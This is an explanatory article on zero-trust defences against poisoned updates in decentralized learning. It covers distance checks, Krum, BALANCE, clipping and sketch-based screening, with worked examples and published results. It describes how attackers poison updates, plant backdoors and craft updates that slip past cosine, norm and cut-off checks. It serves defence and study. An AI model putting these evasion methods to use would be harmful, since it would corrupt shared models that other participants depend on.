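# Zero-trust defences against poisoned updates in decentralized learning

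## Decentralized learning, poisoned updates and zero trust

In decentralized learning, participants train a machine-learning model together without a central server. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains on its own data and exchanges updates directly with some of the others. An update contains either the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the change in those parameters after local training. The raw data stay where they are, which makes the method attractive to organisations that want to learn from each other's records but cannot pool them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists healthcare and autonomous driving among the applications of decentralized learning.

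The exchange also lets any participant do damage. A malicious participant can send parameters that make the receiver's model worse in general, or that make it fail only on inputs the attacker chooses. In a zero-trust defence, the receiver trusts no participant by default. It checks every update, usually by its distance from a reference model and its effect on accuracy, and keeps a running risk score for each sender. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from simulations, and much of it from systems with a central server, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

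### One training round

A round starts with local training: each participant improves its current model on its own data. It then sends the result to its neighbours, the participants with which it has a direct link, and receives theirs. Finally it combines what it has:

w_new = a × own model + (1 − a) × combined neighbour models

The "own model" is the participant's model just after local training. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the participant relies on that model. At a = 1, it ignores its neighbours' models. The participant can combine its neighbours' models with a plain average or a more robust rule, such as taking the median of each parameter. The next round begins from w_new.

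Suppose a model has a single parameter. The participant's own value is 2.0, its three neighbours send 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, and a is 0.5. The neighbours average 2.1, so the new value is 2.05. If the third neighbour sends 12.0 instead, the average rises to 5.3 and the new value to 3.65. With a = 0.9, the same poisoned update would move the participant only to 2.33, but the participant would also learn very little from honest neighbours. The harm also spreads, because in the next round the participant sends its damaged model to its own neighbours.

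Taking part in decentralized learning can make a participant's model more accurate. Fang and colleagues simulated 20 participants, each with ten neighbours, learning to read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. When they trained alone, the worst-off participant misread 29 per cent of the test images. Exchanging updates and combining them by plain averaging reduced that to 10 per cent, close to the 9 per cent of a comparable system with a server. But when four of the 20 participants were malicious, plain averaging ended with an error of about 90 per cent under six of the seven attacks in the main comparison, the same as guessing at random among ten digits.

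Raising a reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. The trimmed mean, one of the guarded rules, drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. Under an attack designed against this rule, the worst error was 80 per cent at a = 0.1 and 43 per cent at a = 0.9. Even 43 per cent is higher than the 29 per cent the participant would have had by staying out.

### What changes without a server

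In server-based federated learning, a central server collects the updates, combines them and sends one global model back to every participant. The participants have to trust that server, and the whole system suffers if it fails or is attacked. However, a central server makes defence easier because it can compare all the updates in a round and look for outliers.

In decentralized learning, each participant sees only the updates its neighbours send and must check them itself with whatever evidence it has. One participant may have no malicious neighbours while another has several, and neither knows which case it is in. A malicious participant can also send different updates to different neighbours, who will not notice unless they compare what they received. Each participant ends up with its own final model, so a defence can protect most of the models and still fail to protect one.

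In *DART*, a study of how well decentralized models withstand poisoning, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) point out that a malicious participant also gains information, because it receives its neighbours' models as a normal part of the exchange and can shape its attack around them. Defence research has mostly focused on other settings, and only four of the 27 entries in their overview of defences were built for decentralized learning.

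*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) argues that decentralized learning is always less robust than federated learning, however the participants are connected and whatever robust combining rule they use. The reason it gives is what the design lets Byzantine participants do, meaning participants that may send anything, from malice or from a fault. One of its attacks cuts a victim off from the network, so that the victim and the honest participants learn nothing from each other. The paper adds that designers can narrow the gap only by giving up efficiency and restricting who connects to whom.

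This does not contradict the results of Fang and colleagues, whose own distance check kept the worst error at 10 or 11 per cent under all seven attacks on the digit task. A decentralized system can hold up well against a given list of attacks and still offer an attacker more openings than a server-based one would.

### Kinds of poisoning

A malicious participant can poison an update by corrupting its training data or by altering the parameters. In data poisoning, it trains normally but on bad examples, such as images of a 3 with their labels flipped to 8. In model poisoning, it changes the parameters directly before sending them, either by adding random noise or by calculating a harmful change that looks ordinary.

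Feng and colleagues consider model poisoning a greater threat than data poisoning because it succeeds more often and is harder to detect, whereas data poisoning needs many bad samples. The digit experiments only partly support this. Under plain averaging, label flipping left the error at 10 per cent, the same as with no attack. But another data-poisoning attack, which altered the features of the training examples instead of their labels, raised the error to 90 per cent, so defenders cannot assume that data poisoning is mild.

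Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular inputs or one class without affecting the rest. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or, in one face recognition experiment, a pair of sunglasses.

Attacks with these aims differ sharply in how easy they are to detect. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that ordinary performance measures usually reveal a general loss of accuracy, and calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. In the digit experiments, the FLTrust defence accepted neighbours' models that pointed in broadly the same direction as the receiver's own. Its test error during a backdoor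 attack was 10 per cent, the same as with no attacker, and did not reveal that 73 per cent of the targeted test examples at the worst-hit participant received the label the attacker wanted.

It is much less clear how often poisoning happens outside the laboratory. NIST describes it as difficult to mount in practice and gives a few documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and a ransomware family that attackers submitted in many similar versions to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Each case involved a service that one company ran and kept updating from outside input, and none involved decentralized learning.

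### Honest updates that look wrong

Updates are harder to check because honest ones often differ, since participants hold different mixes of examples. A clinic for the elderly and a children's hospital see different diseases, so honest training will pull their models in different directions. In their digit task, Fang and colleagues gave each participant about 80 per cent of its examples from a single digit and, in a harsher version, examples of only three of the ten digits. With no attackers, the harsher version had little effect on plain averaging, which still reached a 10 per cent error. But it raised the error from 10 to 46 per cent for Krum, a rule that keeps only the received model closest to its nearest fellow models. A rule that discards most of the models it receives also discards those trained on the digits a participant lacks. False alarms therefore reduce accuracy, and participants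 with unusual data are the most likely to be affected.

### Zero trust and how it maps onto updates

Zero trust comes from company network security. The older approach guarded the network's perimeter and let users and devices move more or less freely once inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020, NIST Special Publication 800-207) compares this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. It proposes shrinking that trusted area as far as possible and assuming that an attacker is already inside the network.

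Under zero trust, no user or device earns trust from its location or owner. Each request for a resource needs its own decision, even if an earlier request was approved. Monitoring continues throughout the connection so that a change in behaviour can lead to a new decision. A policy decision point weighs the evidence and decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection accordingly.

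The decision comes from what the document calls a trust algorithm, which designers have considerable freedom to shape. The algorithm can require a request to meet every criterion, or it can combine weighted evidence into a score and compare that with a threshold. A request that falls short may be refused or given reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. The algorithm can also judge each request separately or take history into account. Rose and colleagues prefer using history where the infrastructure allows it. They give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. Each request is legitimate by itself, so the problem is visible only when the requests are considered together.

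The document is about access to company resources and does not deal with model updates, but its parts carry over fairly directly:

| Zero trust in a network | Counterpart in decentralized learning |
|---|---|
| A request for access to a resource | An update that arrives for merging into the receiver's model |
| The user or device behind the request | The neighbour that sent the update |
| Evidence for the trust algorithm | Distance from a reference model, effect on accuracy, the sender's history |
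| Policy decision point | The code that runs the checks and reaches a verdict |
| Policy enforcement point | The combining step, which applies the verdict |
| Grant, reduce or deny access | Accept, weaken or reject the update |
| Continual monitoring | Fresh checks in every round |

In the one-parameter example, accepting the poisoned 12.0 moved the participant's value to 3.65. If the participant rejects it, the two remaining neighbours average 1.95 and the new value is 1.975. If the participant instead gives it a tenth of the normal weight, the weighted average is about 2.43 and the new value is about 2.21. A weakened update therefore still shifts the model, and the effect may become large if the participant keeps weakening the same attacker's updates for hundreds of rounds instead of rejecting them.

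The analogy has limits. A network can later cut off a connection it allowed by mistake, but a participant that has merged a bad update has already changed its parameters, and everything it learns afterwards builds on them. Rose and colleagues also write for an organisation and its partners, and exclude anonymous members of the public, on whom an organisation cannot impose its internal policies. That scope fits a consortium of hospitals well but is a poor fit for an open network of phones that anybody can join under any name.

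### Who sent it, and what it contains

A receiver has to establish who sent an update and whether its content is safe to use. A valid cryptographic signature shows that the update came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show whether the parameters are any good. An intruder who controls a hospital's systems can send poisoned updates with valid signatures. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Trust Foundation Models*, criticise existing networks of connected devices for trusting a device by default once it has authenticated itself, which they call "a risky assumption".

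Content checks can flag a strange update, but without reliable identities the system can't link the update to a sender, and a sender with a bad record can return under a new name. A risk score therefore needs both content checks and reliable identities.

Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, combines zero trust with federated learning in a design for add-on vehicle electronics. A coordinator rejects or weakens a model update if its size is abnormal, if it lowers performance on validation data, if the device breaks the trust rules, or if the update conflicts with the device's attestation (evidence about the state of its software). A device that fails these checks can still use a model locally but cannot influence the shared one until someone fixes the problem, which is equivalent to reduced access. The design relies on a central coordinator,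 and Puppala evaluated it only on synthetic data for 240 hypothetical devices.

### A family of designs

Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as "a set of guiding principles" rather than a single architecture, and machine-learning researchers have applied those principles in very different ways, so the term in a paper's title does not identify the algorithm used. Li and colleagues build on blockchain-based identities, dividing networks into small segments, and protected hardware. *ZTFed-MAS2S* (2025), a system for filling gaps in wind-power data, computes trust from the cosine similarity between participants' models, meaning how closely their parameters point in the same direction. It raises each similarity to a power to sharpen the contrast, keeps each participant's most trusted peers, and propagates trust through the resulting graph.

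Some accounts of zero trust don't specify an algorithm. In *A Comprehensive Review on Understanding the Decentralized and Collaborative Approach*, Saif, Islam and colleagues (2025) recommend authenticating every participant, monitoring all updates continuously and using anomaly detection against poisoning. This advice is sensible, but the review doesn't specify a test, distance measure or cut-off, so two teams could follow it faithfully and reject entirely different updates. Any claim that zero trust stops poisoning therefore has to specify the checks and their settings.

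### What to settle before choosing a check

Those settings depend on the attacker the designer has in mind, and a check that suits one attacker can be useless against another.

The share of attackers among a participant's neighbours matters more than their share of the whole network. If four of 20 participants are malicious, the overall share is 20 per cent, but a participant with ten neighbours could have all four among them, a share of 40 per cent. Some rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, need the number of malicious neighbours as an input, which nobody can supply in practice. Other rules don't need the number but still require some honest neighbours. The convergence proofs of Fang and colleagues assume that the honest participants remain connected to each other when the malicious ones are removed. In a ring, where every participant has two neighbours, an attacker on each side of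 an honest participant is enough to break that condition.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. The same researchers assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data, the combining rule, the value of a and the full map of connections. This may overstate what most attackers can find out, but it is the safer assumption, because a defence that relies on a secret cut-off will fail as soon as somebody guesses it or works it out by trial and error. However, they also assume that the attacker cannot change the connections, which is reasonable for a fixed group of institutions but doubtful for an open network.

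Malicious participants may also collude. A few faulty devices tend to err in unrelated ways, so each stands out, but participants under one controller can send nearly identical updates. Enough of these updates will look like a consensus under any rule based on agreement among neighbours.

The designer has to decide which harm matters, since this determines what to measure. Test error is enough for a general loss of accuracy, but for a backdoor the tester needs to know how often triggered inputs get the attacker's label. The tester also has to choose whose model to measure. Fang and colleagues report the error of the worst-off honest participant rather than the average, because a low average can hide a few participants whose models the attack has ruined.

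## Measuring how far an update lies from a reference model

A distance check compares an incoming update with a reference model and rejects or weakens the update if the two are too far apart. The check needs no labelled data and little computation. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons of this kind as the basis of most defences for decentralized learning. The designer has to decide how to measure the distance, which model to measure it from and how much distance to tolerate.

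A small example shows what depends on these decisions. After local training, a receiver's model has three parameters, (3, 4, 0). Five neighbours send their own models:

| Neighbour | Model | What it is | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (3.3, 4.1, 0.2) | Honest | 0.37 | 0.999 | 1.05 |
| C | (2, 5, 1) | Honest, unusual data | 1.73 | 0.949 | 1.10 |
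| D | (−3, −4, 0) | Crude poison | 10 | −1 | 1.00 |
| E | (3.4, 3.6, 0.4) | Disguised poison | 0.69 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| F | (9, 12, 0) | Scaled copy of the receiver's model | 10 | 1 | 3.00 |

The receiver sees only the models and whatever it calculates from them. The third column is for the reader.

### What each measure misses

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. The receiver finds the difference between the two models at each parameter, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. For C the differences are −1, 1 and 1, which gives √3, or about 1.73.

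A model's norm is its distance from zero. For the receiver's model, this is √(9 + 16) = 5. The norm ratio is the sender's norm divided by the receiver's. Cosine similarity compares the models' directions and ignores their size. To compute it, the receiver multiplies the two models parameter by parameter, adds the products and divides the sum by both norms. A result of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

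Cosine similarity gives F a perfect 1, although F triples every parameter. The norm ratio gives D exactly 1, although D reverses the whole model, and it makes the disguised poison E look more normal than either honest neighbour. Euclidean distance catches both D and F because it depends on direction and size together. If r is the norm ratio and c the cosine similarity, then

distance ÷ receiver's norm = √(1 + r² − 2rc)

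A model is close to the reference only if the norm ratio r and the cosine similarity c are both near 1. If the receiver tolerates a distance of 0.3 times the norm of its own model, it accepts only models with r between 0.7 and 1.3 and c above about 0.954, so it rejects C on direction alone.

Euclidean distance also has limits, because it reduces all the differences between two models to one number. The model (3, 4, 1.5) lies 1.5 from the receiver, closer than honest C, even though the whole difference is in one parameter, which in a real network might matter a great deal. Conversely, a few anomalous parameters can dominate the distance between two models. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) points out this weakness in rules that rely on that distance.

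Neural networks arrange their parameters in layers, and the receiver can recover some of the lost detail by calculating a separate distance for each layer. Suppose the largest layer of two honest models typically differs by 1.4, and an attacker changes a small final layer by 0.3. The overall distance rises only from 1.40 to 1.43, but the final layer's distance jumps from almost nothing to 0.3. However, the designer has to set a cut-off for every layer, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If the third parameter in the earlier example is a layer of its own, C differs by 1.0 in that layer, E by 0.4, B by 0.2, and D and F not at all, so a strict limit on it would flag C, the honest outlier, before any of the attackers.

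Using several measures together narrows the attacker's options but does not remove them. *Resisting Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via Dual-Domain Distance and Trust Assessment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack against servers that check cosine similarity and norms. The attacker sets the smallest parameters of an honestly trained model to zero and adjusts the others so that the norms still match, continuing until the cosine similarity would fall below a chosen value, 0.9 in the paper's tests. When 60 of 100 participants used the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, plain averaging ended at 10.2 per cent accuracy and the cosine-based defence FLTrust at 60.3 per cent.

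### Comparing models and comparing changes

A receiver can apply any of these measures to the models themselves or to the changes that local training made to them. Models that began a round from the same point tend to look alike whatever happened during the round, so the changes can be more revealing. Suppose that everyone in the example started from (3, 3.8, 0). The receiver's change is then (0, 0.2, 0). Its cosine similarity with B's change is 0.64 and with C's 0.65, but with E's it is −0.33. On the full models E looked more trustworthy than C, and on the changes the order reverses. (The starting point here is convenient, and an attacker who knew of the test could shape its change as well.)

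FORTRESS, a defence proposed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses both comparisons. The server trains its own model on a small clean dataset and calculates 12 distance measures between that model and each participant's, then the same measures between the changes. The measures include cosine similarity and four ways of combining differences, such as the sum of absolute differences, which reflects the total amount of change, and the largest single difference, which picks out a lone extreme value. Others compare the distribution of parameter values, such as their mean, median and spread. A neural network trained on simulated attacks turns these measurements into a judgement about each participant.

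In simulations with a server, FORTRESS detected 98.4 per cent of label-flipping participants on MNIST digits and 99.7 per cent of those using the zeroing attack. It did worse against backdoors, detecting 60.1 per cent of participants who blended a backdoored model with a clean one on CIFAR-10 photographs and 68.6 per cent of those who split a trigger between them on smartphone motion data. Its accuracy also depends heavily on its training data. A version trained on digits detected only 10.3 per cent of label flippers on CIFAR-10, rising to 61.5 per cent after further training on that dataset. When the researchers trained the digit version on some new attacks, its accuracy in recognising honest participants fell from 87.5 to 73.3 per cent.

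The double comparison is harder without a server. A server finds each participant's change by subtracting the global model they all started from. Without that common starting point, a participant that receives only finished models cannot tell how far a neighbour's model moved during the round. Neighbours could also send their starting models, but a malicious one could lie about its own. The researchers suggest that a decentralized participant could use some of its own training data in place of the server's clean dataset, but all their experiments used a server.

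### Which model to measure from

The receiver's own model is the simplest reference. It requires one comparison per neighbour, and colluding neighbours cannot shift it by outnumbering honest ones, but it is only as good as the receiver's own data and history. If C uses its own model as the reference and tolerates distances up to 0.3 times that model's norm, its limit is 1.64. The original receiver's model lies 1.73 away and B's lies 1.77 away, so C rejects both honest models and learns from nobody. A participant that has already merged poisoned updates also measures from a bad reference.

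The receiver can instead compare the updates with each other and look for the one with the most company. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed for servers, is the best-known rule of this kind. They first prove that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates, such as plain averaging, can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, since that participant can choose its update to offset all the others. Krum therefore selects a single update and discards the rest. With n updates, of which up to f may be malicious, it gives each update a score:

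score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

Krum selects the update with the lowest score. With five neighbours and f = 1, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the two closest other models. For B these are E, at 0.30, and C, at 3.14, so B scores 3.44. E scores 4.58, C 7.42, F about 194 and D about 204. Krum correctly selects B, but E's score is close.

The difficulty is choosing f. The original rule requires f to be below (n − 2)/2, which allows only one attacker among five neighbours. The example has three attackers, and setting f = 3 leaves 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 neighbours to compare with. If the receiver sets f = 2, each score uses only the closest model. B and E are each other's closest, so they tie at 0.30, and the tie-break decides whether the receiver adopts the poisoned model.

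Later work relaxed the limit slightly. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises it to just under half the participants by leaving out the f furthest updates instead of f + 1. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a version of this kind. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates around that average, with

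κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

For five neighbours, κ is 8 with one attacker and 18 with two. The guarantee is a multiple of the spread among honest updates, so it weakens when participants hold uneven data.

Krum can select a malicious update even when f is correct. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves this under certain conditions, in a system with a server where attackers see every honest update and make up nearly half the participants. All the attackers send the same update, a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. The distance between these copies is zero, and because the update is small, it can lie closer to scattered honest updates than they lie to one another.

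Krum also takes more computation than comparing each update with the receiver's own model, because it measures the distance between every pair of updates. For ten neighbours, that means 45 distances instead of ten. Fang and colleagues tested Krum after giving it the true share of malicious neighbours. On digits, the worst-off participant's error stayed between 10 and 15 per cent under six of seven attacks, but reached 90 per cent when attackers corrupted the features of their training examples. On clothing images with no attackers, Krum had an error of 26 per cent, against 16 per cent for plain averaging.

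The sender's past updates are a third possible reference. Suppose C sent (2.1, 4.9, 0.9) in the previous round. Its update has since moved only 0.17, which suggests a participant with unusual but stable data. The other references do not provide this evidence in C's favour. But a malicious participant can be consistent too. If D has sent (−3, −4, 0) since the first round, its distance from its own past is zero. An attacker can also keep this distance small by drifting a little each round. History helps the receiver notice when a previously normal neighbour has changed, for instance because an intruder has taken over its device. The receiver must store at least one old model per neighbour to use it.

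### How to set the cut-off

With its own model as the reference and a fixed cut-off of 1.5, the receiver accepts B and E and rejects C, D and F. This keeps out the crude attacks, D and F, but admits the disguised poison, E, and excludes an honest neighbour, C. A cut-off of 2 would also admit C, but no cut-off on this distance can accept C and reject E, because E is closer to the reference.

A fixed cutoff also does not transfer between models. A distance of 1.5 is large for a model with three parameters near 4 but may be trivial for a network with millions. The normal distance also changes during training. In *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2023) tracked models in a server-based simulation with uneven digit data, where a third of the participants flipped labels. As accuracy rose, the Euclidean distances between honest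 models generally shrank, but so did their cosine similarity. Their server therefore relies on cosine similarity while accuracy is low and adds Euclidean distance later.

A cut-off by rank keeps the closest few neighbours, so the receiver doesn't have to choose a distance threshold. UBAR, a decentralized defence with a later accuracy stage, begins this way. If the receiver keeps three of the five neighbours, it accepts B, E and C. The weakness is that the number kept stays the same when the number of attackers changes. Yao and colleagues describe a server that samples ten participants per round from a population with 30 per cent attackers and always keeps seven. The server accepts at least one attacker's update in a round with four attackers, and discards three honest updates in a round with none.

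Robust statistics derive the cut-off from the data. Yao and colleagues use an outlier test that calculates how many standard deviations each model's score lies from the mean, removes those beyond a limit and repeats the calculation until there are none left to remove. Their scores come from distances between the participants' models, but the test also works on the five distances from the receiver. D and F lie 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. With a limit of 1, the test removes both, and in the next pass it removes C, which is now 1.38 above the mean of the remaining distances. B and E remain, as with the fixed cut-off of 1.5. With a limit of 1.3, however, the test removes no models, because the two extreme ones inflate the standard deviation.

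The median resists extreme values better than the mean, but attackers can still shift it. In an example from *Fall of Empires*, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, while the mean of the honest values is 0.1, so the combined update has the wrong sign.

A cut-off can also tighten over time, as in the BALANCE defence, because honest models should grow more alike as training proceeds.

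### BALANCE

Fang and colleagues designed BALANCE for decentralized learning. Each participant uses its own model as the reference and accepts a neighbour's model wⱼ in round t only if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ × exp(−κ × t/T) × ‖wᵢ‖

Here wᵢ is the receiver's model just after local training and T is the total number of rounds. The starting factor γ sets the largest tolerated distance as a share of the norm of wᵢ, and the decay constant κ (unrelated to the κ in Krum's guarantee) sets how fast that share shrinks. The receiver averages the accepted models and, as usual, combines the result with its own model, which has weight a. It needs no information about how many neighbours are malicious or about the rest of the network.

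The experiments use γ = 0.3 and κ = 1. The receiver in the example has a norm of 5, so its radius starts at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The radius shrinks to 0.91 halfway through training and to 1.5 ÷ e, or 0.55, at the end. If the models stayed where they are, the receiver would always accept B and never accept C. It would accept E for the first 77 per cent of the rounds, or about 1,545 rounds in a run of 2,000, and E could do harm in each of them. In practice the models move, and an attacker who knows the formula can move closer as the radius shrinks.

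The rule limits how far any set of accepted models can move the receiver's model in one round. With a = 0.5, the model moves at most half the radius, or 0.75 at the start. The convergence guarantee depends on this limit.

**The guarantee and its assumptions.** The proofs assume that the loss function is smooth, meaning that its gradient (the direction and steepness of its slope) changes at a rate of at most L. They assume that each participant's gradient is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true one, with variance at most δ², which in effect means that every honest participant draws from the same distribution of data. Model norms stay below ψ and gradient norms below ρ, and the connection condition mentioned earlier must hold. For a strongly convex loss, which has the shape of a bowl with curvature at least μ, the expected excess loss of every honest participant after T rounds is at most

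(1 − μη)ᵀ × initial excess loss + 2Lηδ²/μ + 2γρψ(1 − a)/(μη)

where η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. This holds if η is at most 1/(4L) and 1/μ, and γ is at most ρ/(Lψ(1 − a)). The first term shrinks at the same rate as in training without attackers, which is the basis for the claim that attacks do not slow convergence. The second term comes from noise in the gradients. The third is the room that the acceptance rule leaves to attackers, and more rounds do not reduce it. Attackers may therefore leave the speed unaffected and still change where training ends up.

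Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses. For them, Fang and colleagues bound the average squared gradient, which would be zero at a resting point of training, by

2 × initial excess loss/(ηT) + 4Lηδ² + 4γρψ(1 − a)/η

In the digit experiments η was 0.0003, so the last term of the bound equals 2,000 × ρψ. But the assumptions already limit the squared gradient to ρ², so the bound adds information only if ρ is more than 2,000 times ψ. For these settings, the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

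The proof also treats the neighbours' contribution only as a bounded disturbance to the participant's own training, so it bounds the damage from exchanging updates but does not show any benefit. Rangwala and colleagues later derived bounds for the same kind of filter that allow for uneven data. Their bounds grow as participants' data differ more, and those for the honest average also grow when the honest part of the network is poorly connected.

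Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE on five datasets: an artificial regression task, MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images, motion data from 30 smartphone users, and CelebA celebrity photos, which had to be classified by whether the person was smiling. One participant in five was malicious. The table gives the highest error of any honest participant on each of the four real datasets. Entries labelled "worst attack" give the highest such error across seven attacks.

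| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, worst attack | Krum, worst attack | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 91% | 90% | 10% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16% | 90% | 90% | 16% | 17% |
| Smartphone motion | 4% | 99% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| CelebA | 10% | 53% | 48% | 10% | 13% |

On the regression task, BALANCE kept the same mean squared error, 0.36, under every attack, while the error of plain averaging exceeded 100 under two of them. Backdoors succeeded against BALANCE on at most 2 per cent of targeted examples. In one of the seven attacks, which targeted BALANCE, the attackers knew its rule and the honest models, and made small changes to those models. This attack raised the error rate by one to three percentage points on the real datasets.

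Two further attacks, tested on digits, bring the total to nine. One makes changes small enough to be hidden by the normal variation between honest models. The other, called Dissensus, is designed to make honest participants' models diverge. BALANCE had an error rate of 10 per cent under both attacks, while plain averaging had an error rate of 91 per cent under Dissensus.

The 12 communication graphs had 10 to 50 participants and included a ring, a complete graph in which every participant connects to every other, and three random graphs with different shares of links between honest and malicious participants. On the ring, where Krum and the trimmed mean failed under most attacks, BALANCE stayed between 10 and 12 per cent. It reached at most 12 per cent when each participant had a one-in-five chance of dropping out of any round. The researchers also report that it withstood attacks when half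 the participants were malicious.

The three-digit version of the uneven data is the hardest test for a rule that prefers similar models. BALANCE had a 10 per cent error without attackers and at most 14 per cent with them. Under the same attacks, the trimmed mean had errors as high as 83 per cent and the median rule 89 per cent. Honest models evidently stayed within the radius often enough for participants to learn from each other, even though the proofs do not cover this case. How well this result carries over to other tasks depends on γ and κ. The error rose when either was very large, because a large γ admits malicious models and a large κ shrinks the radius so quickly that participants reject honest ones.

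Fang and colleagues compared BALANCE, which tightens its radius, with a version that keeps the radius at 0.3 times the receiver's norm. On digits, the fixed radius did almost as well, with a worst error of 14 per cent against BALANCE's 11. A third version, which used the median distance as its cut-off with 0.3 as an upper limit, had a worst error of 18 per cent. It rejects roughly half the neighbours even when none is malicious.

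Another of their results helps explain why tightening the radius adds so little. When participants combined models by taking medians, an attack in only the first half of training left an error of 55 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the same attack in only the second half. Attacks therefore do more damage in early rounds, when BALANCE's radius is widest. A designer who expects attackers from the start may gain more from a smaller γ than from faster decay, although a smaller γ also rejects more honest models while they still differ.

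### Clipping instead of rejecting

A receiver can also shorten a distant update and keep it. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed this for decentralized learning in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022), and other papers call the method SCCLIP, for self-centred clipping. The receiver draws a ball of radius τ around its own model and pulls every model outside the ball back to its surface:

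clipped wⱼ = wᵢ + min(1, τ/‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖) × (wⱼ − wᵢ)

With τ = 1.5, B and E are unchanged. C becomes about (2.13, 4.87, 0.87), so the receiver keeps most of the contribution from an honest neighbour with unusual data. But D becomes (2.1, 2.8, 0) and F becomes (3.9, 5.2, 0), and both still pull the receiver by the full 1.5. Their pulls cancel out here. If all three attackers sent D instead, clipping would still let them shift the average of the five neighbours by 0.9 in the same wrong direction every round, while rejection would reduce that shift to zero.

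Clipping therefore suits a setting with many honest outliers and few attackers, and rejection suits the reverse. The results of Fang and colleagues fit this pattern. With three digits per participant and no attackers, clipping matched plain averaging at 10 per cent error. Under the strongest attacks on the ordinary digit task, its error reached 91 per cent. The second figure may understate how well clipping works, because in one passage the researchers describe the rule as limiting each received model's norm to the receiver's own, which differs from pulling the model into a ball. That rule would leave D unchanged, since D's norm is exactly 5.

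The radius is as hard to set as any cut-off. The theory behind ClippedGossip uses

τᵢ = √( (1/δᵢ) × Σ Wᵢⱼ × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² )

where the sum runs over honest neighbours only, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of each neighbour and δᵢ is the total weight of the malicious ones. If each of the five neighbours has a weight of 0.2, the formula gives √((0.2 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 3)/0.6), or about 1.02. Only someone who already knew that B and C were the honest ones could do this calculation. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) makes this objection and calls the threshold "a very sensitive parameter". It adds that the effect of clipping too little is unclear.

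### Screening compressed models

Every method described so far requires the receiver to download a neighbour's whole model before deciding whether to reject it. Rangwala and colleagues estimate that a participant with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters would download 72 gigabytes per round. Their method, SketchGuard, first released in October 2025, checks a compressed version of each model and downloads the full one only if the compressed version passes.

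The compressed form of a model is called a sketch. A random procedure assigns each parameter to one of a few hundred buckets and gives it a plus or minus sign, and each bucket holds the sum of its signed parameters. Distances between sketches approximate distances between models. In the example, suppose the first and third parameters share one bucket, with signs plus and minus, and the second is in another with a plus sign. The receiver's sketch is then (3 − 0, 4) = (3, 4) and C's is (2 − 1, 5) = (1, 5). The distance between the sketches is 2.24, while the true distance is 1.73. Two buckets are far too few, but with 400 the estimate is usable even for models with more than 800,000 parameters.

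An attacker who knows the assignment can exploit it. The model (103, 4, 100) has the sketch (3, 4), identical to the receiver's, although it lies about 141 away. SketchGuard counters this with three rules:

- Each participant commits to its model, by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of it, before the network draws that round's random assignment. An attacker cannot then build a model around the assignment.
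- The receiver repeats the exact distance check on every full model it fetches, so the sketch decides only what to download.
- The receiver bans any sender whose full model does not match its fingerprint or its sketch.

The exact check proved necessary. When the researchers removed it and attackers placed their models just outside the radius, at 1.05 times the radius, the sketch let through 17.6 per cent of attempts. Average test error on handwritten characters rose to 68 per cent, from 29 per cent with the check.

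The main experiments used 50 simulated participants and three image datasets. When applied to BALANCE, SketchGuard kept average test error within 0.3 percentage points of BALANCE's. With 30 per cent of participants malicious and sending models that BALANCE rejects, SketchGuard transferred 30 per cent less data than BALANCE. On emulated links between slow edge devices and fast cloud machines, a round took 26 per cent less time, or 39 per cent less if cloud machines also passed on models they had already checked.

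SketchGuard saves data only when participants reject models. With no attackers, or with an attack that BALANCE accepts, it transfers as much data as BALANCE does. Without an attack, its rounds also took 1.21 times as long, because participants wait for each other's fingerprints and sketches. If more than half of a participant's neighbours are honest and pass the check, SketchGuard cannot save more than half the data. The method is therefore most useful to participants on slow connections who expect to reject many neighbours.

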